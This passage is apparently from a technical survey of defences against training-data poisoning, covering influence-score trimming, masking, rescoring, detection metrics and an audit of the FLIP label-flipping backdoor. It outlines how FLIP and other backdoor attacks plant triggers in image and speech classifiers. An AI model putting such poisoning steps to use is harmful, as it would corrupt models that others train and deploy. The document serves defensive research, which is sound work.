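Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, checked this assumption on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, each containing 0.25–25% of the training data, and retrained a logistic regression model without each group. They chose the groups to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The summed scores were often far from the true effects, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89–0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The sums usually underestimated the effects, except for groups whose deletion should lower the test loss, which are the ones a defender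 wants to delete. The five-value example has the same pattern, also because a loss flattens as it falls.

Koh and colleagues also found that the strong correlation need not hold in general. A small regression example shows how it can fail. The model is a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$. The training set has nine examples with $x=1$ and $y=0$, a genuine outlier at $(1,3)$, and two poisoned examples at $(10,10)$ and $(10,9)$. The clean data alone give a slope of 0.3, and the poison raises it to 0.92. The only validation example is at $(1,0)$, and the loss is again half the squared error. The table gives the scores multiplied by 1,000.

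| Example | Score at the start | Score once $(10,10)$ is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine at $(1,0)$ | +4.0 | +6.5 |
| Genuine outlier at $(1,3)$ | −9.1 | −16.6 |
| Poison at $(10,10)$ | −35.4 | – |
| Poison at $(10,9)$ | +8.3 | −41.9 |

With $b=2$, the algorithm deletes the poison at $(10,10)$ and the genuine outlier, and the slope falls only to 0.83. It keeps the poison at $(10,9)$ because that example's score is positive. The fitted line passes slightly above this example, so at first it pulls the slope down a little. Once the other poisoned example is deleted, it is the main reason the slope is too high. Statisticians call this masking. Deleting both poisoned examples would lower the validation loss by about 14 times as much as their summed scores predict.

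*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proved that methods of this type, including Chhabra and colleagues', can fail even in linear regression. Part of the problem is leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the model's prediction for a training example depends on that example's own label. Deleting an example with leverage $h$ actually changes a linear model's prediction by $1/(1-h)$ times the example's influence score, so the scores can rank high-leverage examples too low.

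Correcting every score for leverage still doesn't make them add up. If the training set contains $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, Hu and colleagues show that deleting them all has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, the answer is 6. While one copy remains, it holds the model almost where it was. An attacker who inserts batches of near-identical examples therefore makes each of them look less harmful. Effects can also cancel, so that deleting two examples with harmful scores helps less than deleting one of them.

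Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found masking in data without an attacker. They generated 1,000 ordinary points with a downward trend and added 10 points far to the right, which made the fitted line slope upwards. They then used influence scores to choose the 10 deletions that would change the slope most. The chosen points were a mixture of ordinary points and outliers, and the line still sloped upwards after refitting without them. In another test, a single point a million units out on both axes pulled the line so close to itself that its residual almost vanished, and an ordinary point had a larger influence score.

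These failures don't contradict the high correlations that Koh and colleagues measured. Scores can rank most groups correctly and still be wrong about a few extreme examples, and a defender who deletes the most extreme examples depends on those scores. Koh and colleagues also penalized large weights, which limits how far any deletion can move the parameters, and the correlation rose as they strengthened the penalty. Hu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, looked for the deletions that most change a prediction or a slope, whereas a defender wants to lower the loss across a whole validation set.

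### Rescoring after each deletion

The defender can reduce masking by deleting only the example with the most negative score, retraining, and scoring the remaining examples again. In the regression example, the defender deletes $(10,10)$ first. The score for $(10,9)$ then drops from +8.3 to −41.9, so the defender deletes it next, and the slope returns to 0.3. One-shot deletion also removed two examples but left the slope at 0.83.

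The defender still needs a cap, because rescoring doesn't show when to stop. The genuine outlier still has a negative score after both poisoned examples are gone, so a third round would delete it.

Hu and colleagues compared one-shot selection with rescoring, using linear regression on concrete-strength measurements, logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on handwritten digits. Rescoring found deletions with a larger average effect in all three cases, at every number of deletions they tried. Huang and colleagues also tested several more elaborate methods. Only rescoring with the exact effect of each single deletion passed all their tests, and on the data with 10 outliers it picked exactly those 10.

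Rescoring with ordinary influence scores can still go wrong at the first step. It failed on the point a million units out because the first ranking was wrong and the test allowed only one deletion. Using the exact effect of deleting each point solved that problem. Computing these effects takes little computation in linear regression but generally requires retraining in other models.

Early mistakes are also permanent, since the method never puts an example back. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points, where the aim is to delete the three that together change a line's slope most. The best choice is the three leftmost points, but another point has the largest effect on its own. Stepwise deletion removes that point first, so it can never reach the best set. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which rescoring with exact effects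 failed, though they could construct artificial ones. That is less reassuring against poisoning, because an attacker may construct the data on purpose.

For one kind of model, Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast way to get the best set exactly. In the model $y=\theta x$, deleting a set $S$ lowers the slope by

$$\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{s\in S}x_s r_s}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

where $r_s$ is the residual, $y_s-\hat\theta x_s$. The top of the fraction measures how much the deleted examples pull the slope up. The bottom measures how firmly the remaining examples hold it in place. Their algorithm gives each example the score $x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2$, with $\eta=0$ at first, and selects the examples with the highest scores. It then calculates the true effect of deleting them, uses that number as the new $\eta$, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

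In the regression example with two deletions, the first round selects $(10,10)$ and the genuine outlier, and deleting them lowers the slope by 0.093. With $\eta=0.093$, the score for the poison at $(10,9)$ rises from −1.9 to 7.4, above the outlier's 2.2. The second round selects both poisoned examples, and deleting them lowers the slope by 0.619. The third round selects the same pair.

The algorithm chose the best 100,000 examples to delete out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds. When Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to real studies, they found that stepwise deletion usually achieved nearly the largest possible effect but often chose different examples. In a trial of small loans in Mongolia, stepwise deletion got stuck on a clearly worse sequence of deletions.

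The exact algorithm applies to a single coefficient of a linear model, possibly after adjusting for other inputs. It doesn't cover the accuracy of a typical classifier, so most defenders must choose between one-shot deletion and rescoring. One-shot deletion requires one training run beyond the original, while deleting 600 examples one at a time requires 600. SEVER compromises by deleting a batch in each of a few rounds. This would also work with influence scores, but examples in the same batch could still mask one another.

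### Influence scores in deep networks

Deep networks break the assumptions behind the formula. Their loss isn't bowl-shaped, training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. A common remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. Koh and Liang used damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

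Influence scores have performed worse on larger networks. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, compared scores with the results of retraining for the 30 most influential examples in each of three set-ups, which used standard image networks with 18 or 101 layers. The usual influence scores correlated only weakly with the retraining results. Koh and Liang also made their test easier by continuing to train the existing model after each deletion. A defender who trims would normally train a new model from scratch, which can end up with quite different parameters.

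*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) summarises a dispute about what such failures mean. Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the accuracy of the scores varied with a network's depth, width and regularisation, and called influence functions fragile. Bae and colleagues replied that the scores don't match full retraining but do approximate a related quantity, which is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. Epifano and colleagues attributed at least some of the failures to unstable tests. Trimming succeeds if retraining without the selected examples improves the model, so a score can be useful without predicting the size of the improvement. But it needs to have the right sign for most of the examples the defender deletes.

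Chhabra and colleagues call the question "contentious" and avoid it. They keep the deep network fixed, use its internal representation of each example as the input to a simpler convex model, and compute the scores for that model. This makes the calculation well behaved, but the scores leave out any effect an example had on the network's internal representations. A poisoned example that did its damage by changing those representations could therefore get a harmless score.

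The effect of deleting a group of examples is even harder to estimate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a correction for interactions between the deleted examples. The correction depends on how much the loss curvature of the deleted group differs from that of the whole dataset, and it matters more as the group gets larger. When they deleted half of the training digits for a logistic regression model, the correction improved the correlation between the estimated and true effects by more than 55%. In deep networks, neither the corrected nor the uncorrected estimates were good.

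### Scores without a Hessian

Yang and colleagues propose leaving out the Hessian altogether. The score is then the product of two gradients:

$$I_j^{\text{IP}}=\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top\,\nabla\ell_j$$

An example's score is negative if training on it pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the validation measure worse. In the five-value example, the scores become +4 for each zero and −16 for the 10. Dropping the Hessian only changes the scale of the scores when there is one parameter, but with several parameters it can change their ranking and even their signs.

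Yang and colleagues argue that leaving out the inverse Hessian loses little in deep networks, because damping has a similar effect. If the damping term $\lambda$ is too small, the inverse may not exist, but if it is large, the damped inverse is close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix, so the scores are nearly proportional to plain gradient products. They trained a small neural network on 200 points in two interlocking crescents, with 20 of the labels flipped. The usual scores mixed the mislabelled points with normal ones, while the gradient products separated them clearly. For larger networks, they combine scores from several versions of the model, each with some of its units randomly switched off. They warn that the method can fail if the model is badly undertrained, because its gradients are unstable.

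In an earlier experiment, Koh and Liang used logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 seemed helpful and every 1 seemed harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so all the images point in broadly similar directions. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s. A validation set with both digits would cancel some of this error, but the experiment shows that a defender can lose needed information by leaving out the Hessian.

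### Following the model through training

Tan and colleagues still use second-order information but don't assume that training reached a minimum. They imagine two training runs, one with the example and one without it. At each step, the gap between the two sets of parameters changes slightly. Their method, Diff-In, estimates these changes during a single real run and adds them up. It needs only the product of the Hessian and a gradient, which it approximates by comparing gradients at two nearby parameter settings.

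In the tests with 18 and 101 layers, Diff-In's estimates were much closer to the results of retraining than the usual scores were. When the researchers used it to choose which examples to remove from image and language datasets, it beat the best earlier method by 6–10%. They also applied it to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a corrupted set of school mathematics problems. Adjusting the parameters to cancel the estimated effect of the bad examples raised performance by 8.2%, to within 2.4 percentage points of what full retraining achieved. This adjustment skips the retraining that trimming involves, but it is a demanding test of the estimates. The corrupted examples were noise, though, and a deliberate attacker might be harder to deal with. Diff-In also needs information from throughout training, so a defender who has only the finished model can't use it.

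### One score for each class

A single score can hide a trade-off. Suppose deleting an example would lower the total validation loss on cat pictures by 3 and raise it on dog pictures by 2. The example's overall score is −1, so the trimming algorithm may delete it, even though the model would then get worse at recognising dogs.

Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, give each training example a separate score for each class, using only the validation examples from that class. If all of an example's scores are negative, deleting it should help every class. If some are negative and others positive, the defender has to decide which classes matter more. Separate scores could help against an attack on one class, because harm that is small in the overall loss may be large in that class's own score.

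Nahin and colleagues prefer reweighting training examples to deleting them, because several examples with mixed scores can be useful together. They choose the weights by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under fixed limits. They maximise the total of $w_jP_j^k$ over the classes they want to improve, where $P_j^k$ is example $j$'s score for class $k$ and $w_j$ is the example's weight. They also set a minimum for each class's total, which limits how much any class can lose.

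A defender can't tell from influence scores alone where those limits should be, so Nahin and colleagues try many settings. They train the model for one more pass through the data with each setting and measure its accuracy on every class. They reject any setting that fails to improve accuracy on a target class and penalise those that reduce accuracy on other classes.

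## Why judge the defence by test performance rather than by the poison it finds?

Researchers can grade a defence by how well it separates poisoned examples from clean ones, or by how well a model performs after training on the data that remain. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the first measure. It reported detection accuracy and an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged) with precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned). Accuracy and F1 both averaged above 0.9, but neither measures how well a retrained model would perform.

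Chhabra and colleagues chose the second way when they defended classifiers against attacks on fairness. They reasoned that the defender doesn't know how many examples the attacker poisoned, so the goal should not be to discover those examples. The defender should instead delete a small number of examples and aim for the best test performance. They give this argument in one sentence, which seems to rest on four premises:

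1. Without a known count, a search for poison has no natural stopping point.
2. Some poisoned examples do more harm than others.
3. Some clean examples do harm too.
4. What matters in the end is the model that people will use.

### How well the premises hold

Most detection methods rank the examples by how suspicious they look, and the defender then has to decide how far down the list to delete. One early backdoor defence, spectral signatures, always deletes the 15% of examples that it rates most anomalous, according to *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024). If 1% of the data is poisoned, at least 14 in every 15 deleted examples are clean. Some methods, such as Li and colleagues' filter, set the cut-off from the data, but that filter also deletes data when there is no poison. A defender therefore can't tell whether a stopping rule has stopped in the right place.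 If the goal is test performance, the defender still has to choose how much to delete, but can compare the options by retraining with several trimming amounts and checking each model on the validation set.

Attackers rely on the second premise. In Wicked Oddities, a family of backdoors that Han and colleagues tested, the attacker chooses which images to poison because some contribute more to the attack than others, but recall counts them all equally. An attacker may also plant more poisoned examples than the attack needs, so attack success may not fall in proportion to the number removed. Li and colleagues' filter removed 91% of the poison in one attack, and the attack still worked.

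Chhabra and colleagues support the third premise with evidence from data that nobody attacked. They trained a classifier to predict incomes from 18,000 Californian records from 2014, then tested it on records from Michigan in 2018. Deleting 600 of the Californian records made its predictions much fairer on the Michigan data. A defender who wants a fair model for Michigan would therefore be right to delete those records, even though a detector would correctly keep them because they aren't poisoned.

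The fourth premise is true for someone about to deploy one particular model, but not for someone who wants to publish the dataset or catch the attacker. Even if all four premises hold, they rule out poison recall as the target without justifying average accuracy, because the attacker may have changed something that average accuracy doesn't measure.

### High recall with a bad model, and low recall with a good one

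Two sets of experiments show how poorly recall can predict the final model's performance. In the first, Han and colleagues compared several defences against the bullseye polytope attack, which used 500 poisoned pictures. These included Deep k-NN, which deletes a picture if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and EPIC, which drops pictures whose gradients are unlike the others'.

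The second comes from *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which studies a model that recognises spoken commands. The attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings and relabelled them "left". The table includes spectral signatures and, for comparison, random deletion.

| Attack and defence | Poison recall | Clean removal rate | Attack success rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
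|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, Deep k-NN | 35% | 0.4% | 100%, 0% | 94.6%, 93.9% |
| Pictures, EPIC | 96% | 18% | 100%, 15% | 94.6%, 94.6% |
| Speech, spectral signatures | 70% | 43% | 99.8%, 99.5% | 86.9%, 70.8% |
| Speech, random deletion | 30% | 30% | 99.8%, 99.5% | 86.9%, 86.0% |

Deep k-NN removed only 35% of the poisoned pictures, yet the attack failed in all 20 trials, which shows that a defence can stop this attack without finding most of the poison. EPIC found nearly all of the poisoned pictures, but the attack still succeeded in three of 20 trials. The difference in attack success could be chance, so these results don't show that Deep k-NN is the better defence.

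Reporting only recall would have made the spectral signatures defence look partly successful on speech. It deleted 70% of the poison and reduced the poisoned share of the data from 6.3% to 3.4%, but the backdoor worked as well as before and the model lost 16 percentage points of accuracy. Randomly deleting 30% of the data lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the filter must have removed clean recordings that were particularly important for accuracy.

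### An audit of flipped labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) contains the most direct test of detection scores against retrained models. It studies FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes the labels but not the training images. Such an attack could happen if a company pays outsiders to label its pictures.

In FLIP, the attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor in a private copy of the data, trains models on it and records how their parameters change. Next, the attacker adjusts the labels on the unaltered images until the parameters of a model trained on them change in a similar way. Finally, the attacker picks the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class and relabels each as that class. When the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger, a faint wave pattern, to an image.

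Dey and Islam used 1,500 flipped labels, 3% of CIFAR-10. They tried to get trucks misclassified as deer, dogs as cats, cats as dogs, and cars as trucks. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 94–100%.

#### Where to look for wrong labels

One way to find a wrong label is to compare an image with its nearest neighbours. If most of them have a different label, the image is suspicious. Which neighbours are nearest depends on the features, the list of numbers that represents each image. Dey and Islam kept this test and changed only the features. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

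For dogs and cats, the results were:

- 0.546 with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels
- 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels
- 0.995 with features from the first model's architecture, trained on the correct labels

The third set of features is a control that a defender couldn't use, since a defender who knew the correct labels wouldn't need an audit. The same kind of network gives excellent features when its labels are right, so the first result is poor because the network had learned to fit the wrong labels, and by the end of training it placed a dog labelled "cat" among the cats.

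This explanation applies to tests that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering instead divides each class into two groups without using labels, and looks for a group that stands out. Its AUROC within the class that held the flipped dogs fell from 0.903 with the poisoned model's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's. The flipped dogs stood out in the poisoned model's features because that model had learned the backdoor, which DINOv2 had not.

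#### What each defence costs

The paper that introduced FLIP had recommended a defence called SPECTRE, which uses the poisoned model's features to look for images that are unusual within their class. Dey and Islam compared SPECTRE with an audit that averages the DINOv2 features of each class to get a prototype, then flags images that are closer to another class's prototype than to their own.

| Classes and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
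|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, but only by deleting 20% of every class. The prototype audit deleted 6% of the data and gave a better model. To catch 90% of the flipped labels on trucks, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 clean images and the prototype audit 69. The comparison is fair to SPECTRE in that the results on trucks are close to the published FLIP results, but SPECTRE had to search every class. On dogs and cats, SPECTRE was about as efficient as the audit when Dey and Islam told it which class contained the poison.

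The prototype audit in the table also took its stopping point from another method, since Dey and Islam gave it the neighbour test's totals. The neighbour test's simplest rule deletes an image if most of its neighbours have a different label. This rule deleted 2,981 images for the truck attack and caught 91% of the flips. For the dog attack it deleted 2,728 and caught 68%. A second rule, which splits the scores into two groups, deleted about twice as many images in each case and caught 96–99%. The audit uses a refined version of a basic prototype score. On the basic score, a fixed cut-off of the same size deleted only 61 images for trucks and three for dogs, but the splitting rule deleted 1,405 and 1,630, close to the true count of 1,500, and caught 88% and 71% of the flips. These results only partly support the first premise. A rule can stop near the true count without using that count, but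 the totals for the truck attack ranged from 61 to 5,746, and a defender who didn't know the count couldn't have known which total to trust.

#### When a better detection score left more of the attack

Dey and Islam then made every method delete the same number of images and retrained the model each time. The next table gives the results for dogs and cats, with 2,728 deletions, along with AUPRC, which summarises the precision of the deletions as the defender works down the list. The two neighbour methods differ slightly in how they compare an image with its neighbours' labels. Confident Learning is an established method for finding labelling mistakes.

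| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour labels | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Basic prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.7% | 23.0% |
| Prototypes without outliers | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |

A defender who chose by AUROC would pick neighbour similarity, which left more than twice as much of the attack as either prototype method. AUROC is misleading because it depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, while the defender deletes only the top 5%. A method can rank most clean images below the poisoned ones and still put too many clean images in that 5%.

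AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the list and correctly favours both prototype methods, but it gets some smaller comparisons wrong. Within each family, the method with the higher AUPRC left slightly more of the attack, and the same happened with the two neighbour methods on trucks, at 11.4% and 8.6%. These gaps are only about three points, and when Dey and Islam trained the prototype model three times, its attack success rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so some of the reversals may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between neighbour labels and Confident Learning, which have almost identical AUPRC but left 53.6% and 67.3% of the attack.

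The audit is therefore strong evidence against using AUROC and weaker evidence against using detection scores in general. A score that focuses on the examples the defender would delete is a useful first filter, but someone still has to retrain the model to see how much of the attack remains.

#### When catching more poison stopped helping

Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knew how the audit worked and chose flips that the audit would rate as unsuspicious. When the attacker aimed to evade the prototype audit, that audit caught 28.4% of the flips and the neighbour test caught 45.0%. After retraining, the attack success rates were 24.2% with the prototype audit and 22.2% with the neighbour test, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in three runs. Dey and Islam conclude that removal "saturates", meaning that past some point, catching more poison no longer makes the model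 safer.

Their results across class pairs look similar. The prototype audit's AUPRC was 0.789 for cars as trucks, 0.786 for cats as dogs and 0.727 for dogs as cats, but it left an attack success rate of 24–25% in all three cases.

Removing more poison may still help after a stretch in which it makes no difference. In Thebaud and colleagues' speech experiments, removing 70% of the poison had no effect, but their own filter removed 99.7% and reduced the attack success rate to 0.25%. A few dozen surviving examples were enough to make that rate rise sharply. Both defences in the saturation test missed more than half of the flips, so a far more thorough one might still have made a difference. The saturation test shows that a moderate rise in recall can bring no benefit, so recall is a poor substitute for retraining, but the test doesn't establish a limit on what deletion can achieve.

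The audit covers only one dataset, one type of network and one poisoning budget. A second trigger worked only 32% of the time without a defence, so Dey and Islam drew no conclusions from it. They also point out that DINOv2 already separates CIFAR-10's classes very well, and may have learned this from similar pictures on the web. Medical scans or satellite images might not separate as clearly.

### The case for finding the poison

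Average test performance is a poor measure of a defence against backdoors, because ordinary validation inputs don't contain the trigger. A defender who maximises validation accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer a safe model to an equally accurate one with a backdoor. Dey and Islam could measure attack success only because they had the trigger. In practice, a defender usually doesn't have it, and so can measure neither attack success rate nor poison recall.

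How well accuracy alone works for choosing a model depends on the attack. FLIP lowers ordinary accuracy by about three points, and in the table for dogs and cats the two most accurate models were also the two safest, so choosing by accuracy would have worked well there. Against a backdoor called Wicked-SIG, Han and colleagues found that a defence called Confusion Training gave 94.5% accuracy but left an attack success rate of 76%, while their own method gave 94.0% accuracy and left 34%. A defender who compared only accuracy would have picked Confusion Training.

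Identifying the poison also protects against the next attack, because the defender can trace it to a supplier and stop using that supplier. A defender who only trims each batch leaves the supplier free to try again with better-hidden poison. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes methods that trace a deployed model's error on one input back to the training examples responsible. It extends the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. The server saves the participants' updates at intervals and, after an error, uses them to work out who caused it.

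Known poisoned examples can help find others. Han and colleagues' defence starts from two confirmed poisoned examples, which were enough to find most of the other 498. So an investigation that seems too slow and expensive for one model could still be worthwhile.

Finally, people may reuse a trimmed dataset to train other models. Chhabra and colleagues note that the same example can help one type of model and harm another. A dataset trimmed to suit one classifier may still contain poison that didn't harm that classifier, and it may lack genuine examples that another model needs. Anyone who publishes a dataset can't test every model that others might train on it, so it makes sense for them to ask which examples an attacker changed.

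These are good reasons to find poison, but a trimming list isn't suitable evidence against anyone. The neighbour rule deleted 2,981 images in the truck attack, and about 1,600 of them had correct labels. Li and colleagues warn that removing an example doesn't prove that its contributor meant harm. Influence scores would be even weaker evidence, since they also pick out genuine examples.

### Matching the measure to the aim

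The disagreement is partly about what the defender wants, and different aims call for different measures.

| Aim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Restore a model's accuracy or fairness | That measure on unseen data, after retraining |
| Remove a backdoor | Attack success rate, alongside ordinary accuracy |
| Protect particular inputs | Results on those inputs, including the worst case |
| Publish a cleaned dataset | Poison recall and clean removal rate |
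| Exclude a contributor | Precision, checked separately for each contributor |

Chhabra and colleagues' argument works best for indiscriminate attacks and attacks on fairness, because the defender can measure the damage from both on the validation set. The argument still holds in principle for a backdoor, since what matters is how the retrained model behaves when the trigger is present. But the defender then needs either a likely trigger to test or some other evidence about which examples are poisoned.

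Averages can mislead when the aim is to protect particular inputs. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that an average over random targets mixes inputs that are easy to attack with hard ones. If an attacker can control the result for one file in ten, the average success rate is 10%, but that low average doesn't help a defender who has to protect that file.

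### Which model should the trimmed one beat?

A claim that trimming "improved" a model also needs a point of comparison. There are three useful ones:

- **The attacked model**, trained on all the poisoned data. A defence that doesn't beat it wasn't worth using.
- **The pre-attack model**, trained on the original data. Matching it means that the defence has repaired the measured damage.
- **A clean model trimmed in the same way**, trained on the original data after the same defence has deleted part of it. This shows what the defence does when there is no poison to remove.

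Thebaud and colleagues report all three. Their filter groups similar recordings without using the labels, then deletes any recording whose label is in the minority within its group.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | 86.9% |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 91.4% |
| Never poisoned | 94.6% |
| Never poisoned, then filtered | 93.8% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, and the filter recovered 4.5 of them. Without an attack, filtering lowered the clean model's accuracy by 0.8 points. The filtered poisoned model was therefore 2.4 points less accurate than the filtered clean model. Poison that the filter missed may explain part of this gap, but the comparison is rough because the test recordings for the poisoned models included the clap in one of the twelve classes.

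The pre-attack model also provides a realistic target for attack success. Dey and Islam found that a model trained on correct labels still mistook 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats, because dogs and cats look alike. Even a perfect defence would therefore not have reached zero, and the 24.3% that remained after their audit is about 18 points above that baseline.

Chhabra and colleagues compare the trimmed model with the attacked model and the pre-attack model, and report that trimming can beat both on fairness. They don't compare it with a clean model trimmed in the same way. Trimming also made their unpoisoned models fairer, so some of the improvement after an attack may not come from repairing the attack's damage. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether trimming counters poisoning, but not to a defender who only wants a fair model.

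The comparison works only if every model is trained in the same way. In Han and colleagues' tests of an attack called gradient matching, Deep k-NN deleted about 225 of the 50,000 images, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing less than half a per cent of the data should not lower accuracy by almost five points, so the two models probably differed in some other way. Accuracy after the other defences was also 88–91%. A clean model put through the same process would have shown how much of the fall came from the training itself.

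Few researchers report that comparison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model, and fewer than half report ordinary accuracy. In their own experiments, many defences made unpoisoned models worse. Meta-Sift, which selects a subset of the training data as clean, left an average accuracy of 12.6% on an unpoisoned dataset with 100 classes of pictures, while a defence applied to the finished model left 82.4%.

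## How can the amount to remove be chosen without knowing the budget?

TRIM and Trim-K require the defender to specify how much data to remove, and Chhabra and colleagues' algorithm requires a cap. A poor choice can be harmful. Researchers have found four ways to avoid guessing: testing several amounts, tracking how the training loss falls as examples are removed, comparing an estimator's results at several assumed poison levels, and looking for a natural break in the data.

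### Testing several amounts on validation data

The most direct approach treats the trimming amount like any other setting of a machine-learning system:

1. List some candidate amounts, including zero in case nobody attacked.
2. For each one, delete that many of the highest-ranked examples and retrain.
3. Measure each model on the validation set.
4. Keep the model with the best result.

In the example with ten numbers, suppose the defender also has four trusted values, 0, 1, 1 and 6. The average squared error on these is 8.1 with nothing deleted, 6.3 with one value deleted, 5.5 with two and 6.2 with three. The defender therefore deletes two values, which is correct, although using the training error would have led it to delete three or more. With trusted values of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the defender would have deleted three, because none of them is close to the genuine 8.

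Choosing the amount by validation accuracy requires one training run per candidate amount, and the results are noisy. A measured accuracy of 90% on 1,000 validation examples has a standard error of about one percentage point, though testing every model on the same examples cancels some of the noise when the models are compared. With many candidates, chance has probably raised the highest score a little, so that model's validation accuracy overstates how well it will do on new data.

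### Adding a penalty for deletion

Without validation data, a defender can't choose the amount to remove by minimising the training error, because deleting badly fitted examples keeps lowering it. In *A data driven trimming procedure for robust classification*, Agulló Antolín, del Barrio and Loubes (2018) add a penalty to the error that grows with the amount deleted. They designed the method for outliers in general rather than for attacks.

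Let $R_n$ be the share of $n$ training examples that a classifier gets wrong, and let $b$ be the fraction of examples the defender deletes. If the defender deletes only mistakes for as long as there are any, the error on the remaining examples is

$$R_{n,b}=\frac{\max(R_n-b,\,0)}{1-b}$$

The defender sets a maximum fraction $b_{\max}$, then chooses the $b$ between 0 and $b_{\max}$ with the lowest value of

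$$R_{n,b}+\text{pen}(b),\qquad \text{pen}(b)=\frac{1}{1-b}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2n}}$$

If a classifier gets 12% of 10,000 examples wrong, the sum is 0.141 with nothing deleted, 0.096 with 5% deleted, 0.024 with 12% deleted and 0.027 with 20% deleted. The best choice is 12%, the classifier's error rate. Whenever $R_n+\sqrt{\ln n/(2n)}$ is less than 1, the sum falls until the defender has deleted every misclassified example, then rises. For a single classifier, the rule therefore deletes every example the classifier gets wrong, up to the cap, whether or not an attacker caused the error.

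Agulló Antolín and colleagues support the rule with an oracle inequality, a theorem that compares a choice made from data with the choice of someone who knows the true distribution. Write $R$ for the classifier's true error, $R_b$ for its true error after trimming and $\hat b$ for the fraction the rule picks. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\hat b}]\;\le\;\min_{0\le b\le b_{\max}}\left\{R_b+\text{pen}(b)+\frac{\sqrt{R}}{\sqrt{n}\,(1-b)}\right\}+\frac{1}{1-b_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n}}+\frac{1}{n(1-b_{\max})^2}$$

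All the terms except $R_b$ shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. With 10,000 examples, a true error of 12% and a cap of 20%, the right-hand side is about 0.06, while someone who knew the distribution could reduce the trimmed error to zero. A second theorem covers choosing between families of classifiers at the same time, with a larger penalty for more flexible families.

The theorem gives limited protection against poisoning because it bounds the error on data with the hard cases removed, not the error on clean test data. A classifier that misjudged every member of a small group could have a trimmed error of zero. Within one family, trimming also doesn't change which classifier is best, because the trimmed error never falls when the ordinary error rises. If poison has made the wrong classifier look best, it still looks best after trimming. This applies when the defender measures error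 by counting mistakes. With a smoother loss such as squared error, deleting examples does change the fitted model. Agulló Antolín and colleagues were working on a version for such losses because the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly.

### Watching the training loss: iTrim

Müller and colleagues considered validation data unsuitable for setting TRIM's poison fraction. A defender with a single dataset has to assume that any part held back contains poison too. Their method, iTrim, uses the training loss instead. The loss should fall steeply while TRIM is deleting poison and only slightly once it has moved on to genuine examples. A graph of the loss against the amount deleted then has a kink at the true poison fraction. iTrim searches for the kink as follows:

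1. Choose a maximum fraction and a number of trials, which give evenly spaced candidates starting at zero.
2. Run TRIM with each candidate, fit a model to the remaining data and record its training loss.
3. Find the first candidate whose loss differs from the previous candidate's by less than a threshold $t$.
4. Run TRIM with that candidate and keep the remaining data.

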